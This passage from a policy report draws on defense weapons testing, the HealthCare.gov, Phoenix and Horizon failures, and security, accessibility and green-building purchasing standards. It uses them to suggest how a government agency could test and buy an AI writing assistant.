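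Another objection is that operational tests come too late. Hutchison argues that the focus on them since 1970 was a mistake, because engineers can fix a flaw much more cheaply before production begins. In the 2012 budget, the Pentagon had $60.4 million for overseeing operational tests and only $15.8 million for overseeing developmental ones. Hutchison had been a senior official in the developmental testing office, so he was arguing for the kind of testing his own office oversaw. But the history of the Sergeant York supports his argument, since officials learned of its failings on a realistic battlefield only after it had entered its fourth year of production. An AI buyer that tests only finished models has the same problem, because the developer has already paid for the training by then.

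### The 2025 staff cut

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law didn't require and to reduce its staff. He said this would speed up the delivery of weapons and save about $300 million a year.

The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also ended most of the office's contractor support. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission".

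A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining officers told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. A stoppage on one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

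DOT&E also shortened the list of programs it oversees. The list had 173 weapons in May 2025, and the office then removed 90. Some had been canceled or merged with other programs, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

The number of staff alone doesn't show that oversight has become inadequate. In 1997 DOT&E had 41 authorized staff for operational testing and 219 programs on its list, so each person had more programs than now. But contractors had since taken on much of the technical work, and newer weapons contain more complex software. Losing specialists in fields such as electronic warfare is probably more serious than the drop in total staff. As of June 2026 GAO had not linked any particular faulty weapon to the cuts, and it may be years before anyone can.

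DOT&E's legal powers didn't prevent any of this. The law requires the director to have "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number. If Congress writes CAISI's role into law, CAISI could likewise keep its legal independence but lose the people it needs to run tests.

Weapons programs can also avoid some of the testing rules by using the "middle tier of acquisition," a faster process for developing and fielding new equipment that the Pentagon is using more. DOT&E officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs and of others outside the main category, such as classified ones.

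A buyer of AI should expect the same problem. If the benefits agency required an operational test only for contracts above $1 million, managers in a hurry might buy an assistant through three contracts of $400,000 each. The rule would be harder to avoid if it depended on what the assistant does, such as reading claimants' files.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

The rules for major weapons probably don't apply automatically to most of the Pentagon's purchases of frontier models. In 1997 a program counted as major if it was expected to cost more than $355 million to develop or $2.135 billion to buy, in 1996 dollars. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers had ceilings of $200 million each, below both thresholds. The director can designate a smaller program as major to oversee its tests. But the rule on full production covers weapon systems, so it would not cover an assistant that summarizes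 reports.

In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, such as a drone that chooses its own route. Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered the staff cuts. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, argued that the military would need more testing experts as AI and complex software became more common.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office has run its own trials of language models. In January 2025 it announced the results of a pilot in military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models. They used the models to summarize clinical notes and as a chatbot giving medical advice, and recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. As in an operational test, the people trying the models were like those who would use them at work. But the office wanted the results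 to help it write policy on generative AI, not to decide whether to buy one of the models.

Outsiders know less about the models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department has disclosed so little about its agreements with the models' suppliers that the public can't tell whether any of them had to pass a test.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for the benefits agency is to test the assistant with the people who will use it. Its 913-letter test measures how often the assistant puts private information into a draft, but not how often a tired employee approves such a draft. At 20,000 letters a year, a 0.8% leak rate would produce 160 leaks. If staff catch 90% of them, 16 reach the wrong person. If staff come to trust the assistant and catch only half, 80 do, though the assistant could pass the same test in both cases.

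The Apache trial suggests comparing the assistant with the agency's current process. Suppose employees working without it disclose private information in 0.5% of replies, or 100 letters a year. The assistant would then be an improvement even with inattentive reviewers, although the agency would still want to make them more attentive. Without the comparison, the agency might reject the assistant because of its 80 leaks and return to a process that produces 100.

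The agency should also assign testing to someone whose career doesn't depend on the purchase. That person could report to the agency's inspector general or to Congress as well as to the director, so that managers couldn't hide a bad result. An outside laboratory doesn't solve this problem if the managers who want the assistant can choose which results to pass on.

A weapon supplier has more reason to care about the tests than a frontier developer does. Ford designed the Sergeant York for the Army and couldn't sell it to civilian buyers after Weinberger canceled it, whereas a developer that fails the benefits agency's test can sell the same model to thousands of other customers. The Pentagon also pays for much of a weapon's development, so it can ask for a different design. DOT&E's right to see records covers only those held by the Defense Department, so an AI buyer with the same right would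 still have to negotiate access to the developer's records.

Models also change much faster than weapons. The Army and DOT&E took about three years to test the M1A2 tank, fix its safety problems and test it again. The problem they were studying in 1993 was still there in 1995. An AI vendor that updates its product every month would change it about 36 times in three years.

The agency can roughly copy the limited production rule for AI by limiting the number of users until the operational test ends. If 400 of its 2,000 employees get the assistant, they will handle about 4,000 of the 20,000 relevant letters a year and reach 913 letters in about 12 weeks. But a vendor that updates the assistant monthly would change it two or three times before the trial ended.

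The agency could ask the vendor to keep one version unchanged during the trial, and could repeat the trial with each major new version. The 30-day overlap between old and new models in GSA's clause would help a little, but only about 1,640 relevant letters arrive in that time. To test the new version on 913 of them, the agency would have to give it to more than half its staff before knowing whether it was safe. It would do better to negotiate for three months of overlap, or to run its archived letters through the new version first and use the 30 days to see how a smaller group of employees handles the drafts.

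## Why test warnings did not stop failing government software

A bad test result protects a buyer only if somebody acts on it. DOT&E has no veto, so the Pentagon could approve full production of the M1A2 tank despite the office's unfavorable report. Managers also put three civilian systems into use after tests or reviews had found serious faults: HealthCare.gov in the United States, the Phoenix pay system in Canada and the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain. None of them used a frontier model, but investigators later examined the emails, contracts and test records, so there is unusually good evidence about who heard the warnings.

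### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, required the federal government to run an online insurance marketplace for any state that didn't set up its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the health department, was responsible for this work. Under its contract, CMS paid the main contractor, CGI Federal, its allowable costs plus a fixed fee, so CMS paid even for the hours CGI spent correcting its own defects.

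GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) found that CMS started work on the site without effective planning or oversight. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 people and traced the problems in more detail. CMS was still settling some of the program's policies in June 2013, less than four months before the site was due to open, so programmers had to write software for rules that kept changing. CMS planned an end-to-end test, which imitates everything a customer does from opening an account to choosing a plan, but never completed one because the pieces of the site arrived too late.

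The tests that did take place went badly. In July 2013, a week after the contractor was due to deliver a fairly simple account-creation tool, CMS staff found 105 defects in it. Less than five days before the launch, a limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS then had another contractor double the computing capacity in 72 hours.

CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, but few people saw all of them. One reviewing firm's 11 reports went only to technical staff, while recommendations from McKinsey, a consulting firm, went only to senior officials. The project's chief technician didn't know what McKinsey had found. As the problems grew, staff became reluctant to report them, partly because they still expected to succeed and saw little benefit in causing alarm.

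Nobody in CMS's leadership seriously discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required the site to open on October 1, but it required insurance coverage to begin by January 1. Others feared a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI didn't ask for more time because the White House had publicly promised the date and CGI assumed CMS would refuse.

On HealthCare.gov's opening day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as expected, and six managed to choose a plan. CMS and a team of outside engineers had the site working by December 1, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, partly because CMS had added work. According to GAO, CMS refused to pay its contractor CGI about $267,000, roughly 2% of CGI's fee. A contractor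 that expects such a small penalty has little financial reason to stop a launch.

### Phoenix

Canada's government wanted Phoenix to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt a commercial payroll program. IBM priced the work at C$274 million, but the department's budget was C$155 million. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that, to close the gap without asking for more money, the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of back pay, and skipped some of the tests.

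The department had listed 984 functions that its pay staff would need at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. About 16 of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department hadn't retested them, so 41% of the sample was missing or known to be faulty.

The plan also included a pilot in one department to find out whether Phoenix was ready, while the old system went on paying everyone. In June 2015 the executives canceled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

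In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies told the Phoenix project team that they had significant concerns, some of them about incomplete and unsuccessful testing. On February 11, Gartner, a consulting firm hired by another part of the government, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. The department had also commissioned an outside review, and the reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready. But the executives had approved the reviewers' questions and their list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

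On February 18, six days before the launch, the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, that everything was ready, but didn't mention Gartner's report. Nobody recorded a formal decision to launch. The auditors questioned whether the executives fully understood the problems, but concluded that they had put the schedule and budget ahead of whether the system worked.

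By June 2017 the government had more than C$520 million in uncorrected pay errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments. About half of employees had a mistake in one April 2017 paycheck. The government had expected the whole reform to save C$70 million a year.

### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting and sales system that Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches around 2000. ICL, which Fujitsu partly owned and later absorbed, supplied it. Many branches belonged to subpostmasters, who ran them under contract and had to make up any shortfall in the accounts. A software error could make a subpostmaster appear to owe money that had never gone missing.

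Unlike the other two buyers, the Post Office had a contract with a clear pass-or-fail condition. Under the July 1999 terms, it could refuse Horizon if testing left even one high-severity fault or more than 20 medium ones. Under the previous, stricter contract, a single unresolved medium fault was enough to fail acceptance, but the buyers could terminate only over a high-severity fault or at least ten medium ones. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* reports that the supplier and the Post Office tried the system in 300 branches that year and subpostmasters struggled to balance their accounts.

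The most important fault, Incident 376, caused mismatches in branch accounts. In an August 1999 document, the supplier acknowledged that a subpostmaster might have to account for an error "produced by system failure rather than human failure". The Post Office rated the fault high. The supplier rated it medium, then low in another version of the document two days later. Post Office Limited gives this account in its closing submissions to the public inquiry, where a Fujitsu witness conceded that any rating other than high was indefensible. One high fault could block acceptance while 20 medium ones could not, so the supplier had a strong reason to argue for a lower rating.

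Horizon failed acceptance on August 16 with three disputed high-severity faults outstanding. The Post Office and the supplier then amended the contract and held seven workshops on repairs. ICL Pathway's *Acceptance Proposal* (1999) records the Post Office's objection that the supplier's plan for Incident 376 was "still immature" and would deliver extra checks too late. On September 24 the Post Office accepted Horizon anyway, in return for the supplier's promise to use "reasonable endeavours" to fix the remaining faults. It kept the right to postpone the next stage of the rollout if the supplier missed certain targets.

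The Post Office did suspend the rollout in November, but it resumed in January 2000, after the measured rate of account discrepancies had fallen to 0.06%, a tenth of the agreed limit. Even at that rate, 18,000 branches each submitting a weekly account would have produced about 11 discrepancies a week. The Post Office checked each account by recalculating it from the transaction data it had received and comparing the result with the supplier's version. This check would have missed an error if Horizon had put the same wrong figure in both the data and the account.

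The Post Office says it never saw a 1998 report in which the supplier's staff described "significant deficiencies" in the Horizon sales software. It has an obvious interest in blaming Fujitsu, but it also concedes that it should have listened to its own technical staff. Its reasons for accepting the system are less clear. Officials at a June 1999 meeting said that postponement was out of the question despite serious problems, according to Computer Weekly. The inquiry has yet to rule on any of this. As of July, the volumes on Horizon's early years were still some months from publication, according to the chair's *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).

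After the rollout, the Post Office depended on Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, for much of what it knew about the system's faults. It also trusted its own IT department. In Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, an executive who looked into complaints says IT colleagues told them there was "no foundation" to the complaints. Between 2000 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters of crimes such as theft and fraud based on Horizon evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies*.

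When 555 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office still maintained that Horizon was robust and blamed shortfalls on their carelessness or crimes, according to Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*. The High Court found that the system contained bugs, errors and defects. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted by Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The inquiry also found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew that a later version could show gains and losses that weren't real.

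### Four kinds of failure

A warning can fail to stop a launch because the buyer specified the wrong thing, tested too little, didn't get the result to the right person, or had nobody able and willing to act on it. All three projects had some version of each problem.

| Failure | HealthCare.gov | Phoenix | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | CMS changed requirements well into 2013 | Executives cut functions to fit the budget | The check on Incident 376 compared two sets of Horizon records |
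| Testing | CMS never finished an end-to-end test | The department canceled the pilot and didn't retest failed functions | The Post Office couldn't inspect the detailed design or code |
| Reporting | Technical staff and senior officials saw different reviews | The deputy minister heard only from the project's executives | The supplier kept a critical report to itself, according to the Post Office |
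| Authority | Leaders never seriously considered a delay | The executives responsible for the schedule decided to launch | The Post Office relaxed the conditions after Horizon failed |

A stricter evaluation would have dealt with most of the testing failures. If CMS had needed a complete end-to-end test at a stated number of users before it could open the site, it would have learned before October that customers couldn't get through. Writing the test early would also have exposed some of the specification problems, because nobody can write a pass mark for a rule that officials haven't decided. But executives who can delete functions from a product can usually delete them from the test too, so the Phoenix team would have had to test against the original list of 984 functions.

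Publishing the test results would have let the deputy minister read about the failed functions without relying on the three executives, and let the 14 worried departments compare their concerns with the evidence. The Phoenix review shows that hiring an outsider isn't enough if the project's managers choose whom the outsider talks to.

Better testing does much less to give a failed test the authority to stop a purchase. Horizon's testers found the fault and classified it correctly, and the contract let the Post Office refuse the system, but less than six weeks later the Post Office accepted it on easier terms. An AI developer that has seen a buyer do this will expect to negotiate after a failed safety test, and may put more effort into preparing for that than into fixing the model.

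Inquiries seldom examine projects that received similar warnings and turned out fine, so it's easy to judge the people who ignored the warnings too harshly. A CMS official recalled a feeling that "it is always like this on major projects". Suppose 30% of large software projects fail badly, and that all of the failures and 60% of the successes receive serious written warnings. A manager who gets such a warning should raise the estimated chance of failure only from 30% to about 42%.

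Now suppose that a good end-to-end test is failed by 90% of the projects heading for failure but only 5% of the others. A failed test would raise the chance that a project is heading for failure to about 89%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest why a buyer should want a test with a pass mark agreed in advance, not just another consultant's list of risks.

### When CMS put testing before the deadline

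CMS handled the next enrollment period differently. On April 1, 2014, the day after the first one closed, its managers began three days of meetings in which they cut about half of the requested new functions. They set October 7 as the last day for ordinary programming, more than five weeks before the site reopened on November 15. After October 7, programmers could only fix problems that testing had revealed. CMS also bought more computing capacity for tests and held back new functions that weren't ready.

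The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS's work was much better than in 2013, even though the site now also had to renew existing customers' coverage. Testing probably wasn't the only reason. By then, CMS also had a working website, a new main contractor, and staff who had just lived through a very public failure.

Delaying a function is safer than launching a broken one only if the substitute works. As part of the cuts, CMS postponed an automated system for paying insurers and kept using a manual process. Auditors later found that this process had no effective controls to detect possible payment errors.

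CMS had also delayed an earlier website, the one for Medicare Part D, the federal prescription drug program. It opened three weeks late, after missing its planned date and two more promised dates. Some people working on HealthCare.gov may have assumed that officials would again postpone a launch at the last minute if the site wasn't working.

### Staged delivery and small contracts

Many software managers would say the real mistake was to build something huge and switch it on all at once. They would rather divide the work into small contracts, release each piece to a few users and fix it before moving on. One health department official called launching HealthCare.gov to 300 million Americans on the first day "a crazy idea". Gartner similarly advised starting Phoenix in a few departments with simple payrolls, and running the old system alongside it to compare results.

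The case for starting small is strong, because a fault that the tests miss will then harm fewer people. But small contracts didn't prevent HealthCare.gov's failure. CMS had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to an inspector general's summary carried by beSpacific. The company that built the login system didn't know that every visitor would have to use it, so it planned for too little traffic. Dividing a project among more suppliers creates more connections between their products that need to be tested.

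Phoenix went live in two stages, in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. The executives had shortened the gap between the stages from seven months to two. The Auditor General of Canada later calculated that about 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on April 6, and the remaining departments joined 15 days after that payday. Officials may not have known the error rate at the time, but a staged rollout is useful only if someone measures the results of each stage and can cancel the next.

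For the benefits agency, a small trial and a formal test would catch different faults. If 50 of its 2,000 employees try the assistant for a month, they'll handle about 42 letters that ask for someone else's information. If somebody checks every draft, the agency has an 88% chance of seeing at least one leak from an assistant that leaks 5% of the time, but only a 34% chance if it leaks 1% of the time. The agency should therefore use the 913-letter test to judge the leak rate, and the trial to find problems the test can't reveal, such as employees pasting a draft into the wrong claimant's file.

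### The authority to stop a launch

An independent tester can report a failure to the benefits agency's director, but the manager who promised staff an assistant by January could launch it anyway. The agency could prevent that by requiring the assistant to pass before launch. The director might still need to override a failure in an emergency, but should have to do so in writing, with published reasons and an expiry date. GSA's right to suspend a model helps once the model is in use, but stopping a launch is easier because nobody depends on the model yet.

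CMS had part of this arrangement. A few days before the launch, its chief information security officer warned that the main HealthCare.gov system hadn't had enough security testing. The head of CMS then personally signed a six-month authorization that required more tests, which CMS ran in December. A named person had accepted the risk for a limited time, which no one did for Phoenix. But the authorization covered security, not whether customers could buy insurance, and the official who signed it was also committed to the launch date.

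The agency should treat any change to the pass mark after a failure as an override. Otherwise its contract staff could turn a failed test into a pass by amending the contract, as the Post Office did. The tester should also decide how serious each fault is, after hearing the vendor's arguments, because a vendor can avoid a lot of work by getting a high-severity fault relabeled as medium.

The agency should also check which deadlines the law actually fixes and leave time for a second attempt before them. HealthCare.gov was working two months after its launch. If CMS had waited until December 1 to open it, customers would still have had just over three weeks to sign up for coverage starting in January. A delay wasn't certain to work, because the repairs might have taken longer without the public embarrassment that brought in outside engineers, but CMS never examined the option.

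If repairing and retesting the assistant would take eight weeks, the agency should finish its first test at least eight weeks before the launch. But an AI buyer doesn't control every date, because the developer decides when to retire a model.

Buyers need a fallback in place before they test a new system. Canada's reform replaced about 1,200 pay specialists with 550 positions, and by January 2016 officials were arguing that they had to launch the new Phoenix pay system partly because they lacked the money and staff to keep the old one running. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and the plan was little help because all but one of its scenarios kept Phoenix running while staff fixed the problems.

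The benefits agency can avoid this by keeping its letter writers until the assistant has passed both the 913-letter test and the trial with staff. Suppose keeping 40 writers for three more months costs $900,000. If there is a 20% chance that the assistant will fail, and launching a failed assistant would cost $10 million in leaks and repairs, being able to wait saves an expected $2 million. The vendor will also know that the agency can manage without its product, so it will have more reason to fix the assistant before the test.

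## Whether purchasing standards spread to the wider market

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its requirement and the vendor repairs its assistant until it passes. The vendor's other customers benefit only if it sells them the repaired version or if they start making the same demands. Governments have used purchasing standards to promote computer security, accessible technology and green buildings, with very different effects on what other buyers could get.

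### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US military wanted to let several people use one computer at once, even if some weren't cleared to see the secrets stored on it. An expert panel reported that nobody could yet build a computer that would keep those secrets safe. The Pentagon first paid contractors to develop secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to rate the products that computer companies already sold, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Lipner reviewed the rating criteria before their release and later led Microsoft's program for writing more secure software.

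A center at the National Security Agency published the criteria in 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book. The levels ran from D to A1:

| Rating | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and a log of what users do | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users can't override | 28 |
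| B2 and B3 | The same labels in a more rigorously built system | 11 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

The center expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the highly secure systems it really wanted, but few did. By the end of 1990, evaluators had completed only 20 evaluations, some of them for new versions of the same product.

One reason was that vendors and evaluators disagreed about what the criteria meant. For example, they argued over whether the access rules covered the channels that programs use to exchange messages. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2 products, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use.

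The bigger problem at the higher levels was a lack of buyers. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, canceled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting firm. Commercial customers did not want secrecy labels, and a Navy experiment found that an email system using them was almost unusable.

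The government then settled for a less demanding rating. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Annual evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies could hardly find a commercial one without a C2 rating, and private customers got the same access controls and logs. Lipner thinks this is the best argument that the Orange Book succeeded, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added those features anyway.

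### The Common Criteria

European governments had meanwhile created their own ratings, so vendors often needed two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international scheme agreed in the late 1990s, replaced both sets of ratings. Private laboratories took over the testing in the United States. Since July 2002, federal policy has required evaluations for commercial security products bought for national security systems, such as those containing classified information. Agencies must still choose these products from an approved list, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025).

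GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes how the American program worked. A vendor chose one of ten accredited laboratories, negotiated the price and wrote the security claims that the laboratory would check. If the laboratory found a flaw in one feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. An AI vendor with the same freedom could find that its assistant leaked information in online chats, drop chat from the test and earn a certificate that covered only letters.

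Program officials said that the evaluations found software flaws in nearly every product and led to an average of two or three fixes each. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed products, which could help all their customers. But the officials and vendors had a stake in the program, and nobody had measured its effectiveness. Officials said confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories made it hard to collect the necessary data on flaws.

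Vendors spent about six months preparing documents before testing could begin. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the list didn't have the latest versions and seven that it lacked products they needed. The policy allowed agencies to defer compliance case by case when evaluated products didn't meet their needs or used outdated technology. This was sensible, but it meant slow testing gave agencies a reason to buy untested products.

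Lipner is more critical of the results. In the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American program concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost and switched to narrower tests of specific features.

### Accessible technology

Section 508, the law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, is the main example used to argue that federal purchasing can change a whole market. Vendors use an accessibility conformance report to describe how well a product meets the standard. Tillipman argues that other public bodies and large companies also began to demand these reports, until the federal standard became the market's baseline.

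The latest government figures show that many products in federal use still fall short of the Section 508 standard. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 60 agencies averaged 1.96 out of 5 for conformance, and only 37% of their most-viewed public web pages fully met the standard. Results varied widely, and the Social Security Administration reported 100% conformance for its most-viewed technology (Government Executive, 2026).

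These figures don't refute Tillipman's claim. Agencies produce many of the web pages and documents themselves, and the assessment includes no private companies for comparison. Commercial products might also have been much worse without the law. The software figures are more relevant, since agencies buy much of their software. Agencies had tested only 5% of their software in the past year, and 47% of what they tested fully conformed, so they could confirm that the standard was met for only about 2% of it.

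Forty-eight percent of agencies "almost always" put accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% almost always verify what the vendor delivers. Agencies also told GSA that vendors' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable. Across agencies, GSA found that the conformance of tested products had no meaningful correlation with good purchasing practices but a moderate one with good testing and repair. The comparison is rough because agencies that test more of their technology tend to report lower conformance.

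The law also has exceptions. An agency may buy the product that best meets the standard if nothing on the market meets it fully. Eight agencies reported a total of 979 such exceptions in force, and about half of all agencies had no system for tracking them. If AI buyers demand safety reports but seldom test the models, vendors will have good reason to improve the reports rather than the models.

### Green buildings in California

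The best evidence that a government's purchasing can change private decisions comes from construction. In the 2000s, some California cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED. LEED is a rating scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council that gives points for features ranging from bike racks to the cleanup of polluted land. Irvine, for example, decided in 2005 to require LEED certification for new public buildings larger than 5,000 square feet.

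Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether private developers in these cities also followed the rules, although they weren't required to. Cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and greener than other cities, so Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 other California cities, weighted so that the two groups had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses among their registered cars. The groups then also looked similar in income, education and the number of solar installations. Simcoe and Toffel left out cities that also imposed green rules on private buildings.

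Simcoe and Toffel counted the private buildings that developers registered for LEED certification between 2001 and 2008. Cities with a purchasing rule had about 2.1 more private registrations for each year the rule had been in force. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, relative to an average total of 7.4 registrations per city.

The rules also seem to have had an effect outside the cities that adopted them. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that bordered an adopting city, but had no rule of their own, with 291 similar cities. Registrations were 12% higher in the bordering cities. This makes faster approval of green projects a less likely explanation for the effect in the adopting cities, because officials there had no control over permits in neighboring cities.

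When Simcoe and Toffel followed the cities year by year, the increase in the 26 adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, although the increase among their neighbors was significant. This could be because 26 cities is a small sample, but it makes the 30% figure less certain.

Simcoe and Toffel then looked for the reason. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener residents. If they had worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices, it should have been larger in small cities, where there was less competition. They found neither pattern. The best remaining explanation was that architects and builders wouldn't learn LEED without customers, while developers wouldn't commit to LEED without experienced architects and builders. City contracts gave the professionals a reason to get trained, and private developers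 could then hire them.

A further test supports this explanation. Purchasing rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away increased the local supply of accredited professionals, which led to more private registrations. The test relies on the assumption that those rules affected local developers only through that supply.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result everywhere. Governments accounted for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Green buildings rented for 3% to 5% more, so developers had their own reasons to build them, and LEED was still new enough for government demand to affect its adoption. The study didn't measure whether the additional buildings saved energy or reduced pollution.

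### Cloud services and defense contractors

FedRAMP, the security program for cloud services, began as guidance and was later written into statute. It gives agencies a common security baseline so that each one doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis, which makes authorization valuable to cloud companies.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took a similar path. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The program certifies contractors that hold such information, and a contract clause now lets the Pentagon require a particular CMMC level. According to Tillipman, industry opposition narrowed the program and delayed it for years.

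Both programs show that companies will meet a security standard when they can't make a sale without it. They are much weaker evidence that other customers benefited, because a cloud company can offer agencies a separate service, as Amazon does with GovCloud, and a contractor can keep Pentagon files on a separate network without changing its other computers. Tillipman describes how the programs became conditions of sale, but not what they cost or whether they prevented any breaches.

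The cost of certification can also change who sells to the government. Suppose certification costs $200,000, whatever the size of the firm, and Pentagon work earns a 10% profit. A contractor with $50 million in Pentagon sales makes $5 million and will readily pay. A firm with $500,000 in sales makes only $50,000, so it will probably leave the market. The Pentagon's suppliers may then be more secure but fewer in number, and the firm that left has no reason to improve its security.

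A similar effort for ordinary software stalled. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into the systems that SolarWinds, a software company, used to write its products. The government responded with plans to buy only securely developed software. From June 2024, suppliers of critical software had to attest that they followed certain practices, such as controlling access to the systems where they write code (Dempsey, Lipner and Lewis, 2024, *Making Attestation Work for Software Security*). But the formal purchasing rules had been stuck since 2022 at the FAR Council, which writes the federal purchasing rulebook (Leiserson, *F5, SolarWinds, and the Lethargy of the FAR Council*). In 2025 the council still expected no initial action until mid-2026. An article in Lawfare argues that this failure, despite support from both parties, casts doubt on the idea of using federal purchasing to make everyone's software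 more secure.

### The conditions for spread

| Standard | Did other buyers want it? | Could vendors limit it to government customers? | Did government buyers enforce it? | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 | Some features | Yes, but most vendors rated their standard products | Yes, in effect | Basic security features |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Hardly at all | Yes, as separate products | Little | Almost nothing |
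| Section 508 | Yes, according to Tillipman | Yes, but at extra cost | Weakly | Conformance reports, and an unknown amount of accessibility |
| LEED | Yes, for higher rents | No, because private developers could hire the same professionals | Yes, on city buildings | Private registrations and trained professionals |
| FedRAMP and CMMC | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Compliance among government suppliers |

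There are few cases, and only the LEED study has a comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor matters. Still, the cases give AI buyers some idea of where to concentrate their efforts.

Demand for frontier models looks more like demand for secure computers than demand for buildings. Lipner concludes that government was too small a customer to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. Even the Pentagon's 2025 award was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, and a city has far less influence. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes leading a San Antonio team that ran nearly 30 technology trials and then added AI requirements to the city's purchases. The team soon found it lacked the market power to make those requirements work. Royall wants cities to buy jointly, using the same performance standards.

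A small buyer can still get a developer to make an inexpensive improvement for all its customers, as happened with C2. Under the decision rule for compliance, a developer might agree to keep better logs for a modest contract, but it wouldn't retrain its main model. Buyers with little bargaining power should therefore first ask for changes that cost the developer little and would be awkward to withhold from other customers.

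The biggest obstacle to standards for frontier models spreading to the wider market is probably that developers can easily make a separate government version, since they can switch on safeguards for one customer at a time. Vendors seeking a C2 security rating found it convenient to submit the operating system they sold to everyone, but an AI developer has no such reason to keep its customers on the same settings.

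Suppose the vendor adds a filter that cuts the benefits agency's leak rate from 3% to 0.15%, while an insurance company uses the same model without the filter. The filter may still help the insurer, because the vendor can offer it to another customer at very little extra cost. The insurer will decide whether the protection is worth the added cost and inconvenience. If the filter also blocks 2% of harmless replies, the insurer might leave it off, much as commercial customers ignored the Orange Book's secrecy labels.

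The agency's contract could require the vendor to turn on the tested safeguards by default for its ordinary business customers, who could still switch them off. The vendor would probably charge the agency more for this term, since it might lose customers who disliked the safeguards.

Slow testing is a problem for any standard that applies to a particular version. Common Criteria vendors needed about six months to prepare their documents before testing, and an AI product updated every month would change about six times in that period. The Common Criteria program tried to solve this by letting vendors submit only the changes in a new version. An AI buyer couldn't safely accept only the changes, because a retrained model needs the full test again.

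Another approach is to judge how the developer works instead of each product it releases. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, favors requiring suppliers to be open about their development practices. Livesay (2024), in *NIST advisory board chair raises issues with establishing liability regime*, reports that Lipner also argues federal purchasing can improve security across the technology industry. This view is more optimistic than his history of the Orange Book, but the two are compatible. A company that improves how it writes software may improve everything it sells, and its practices don't become outdated with each new version.

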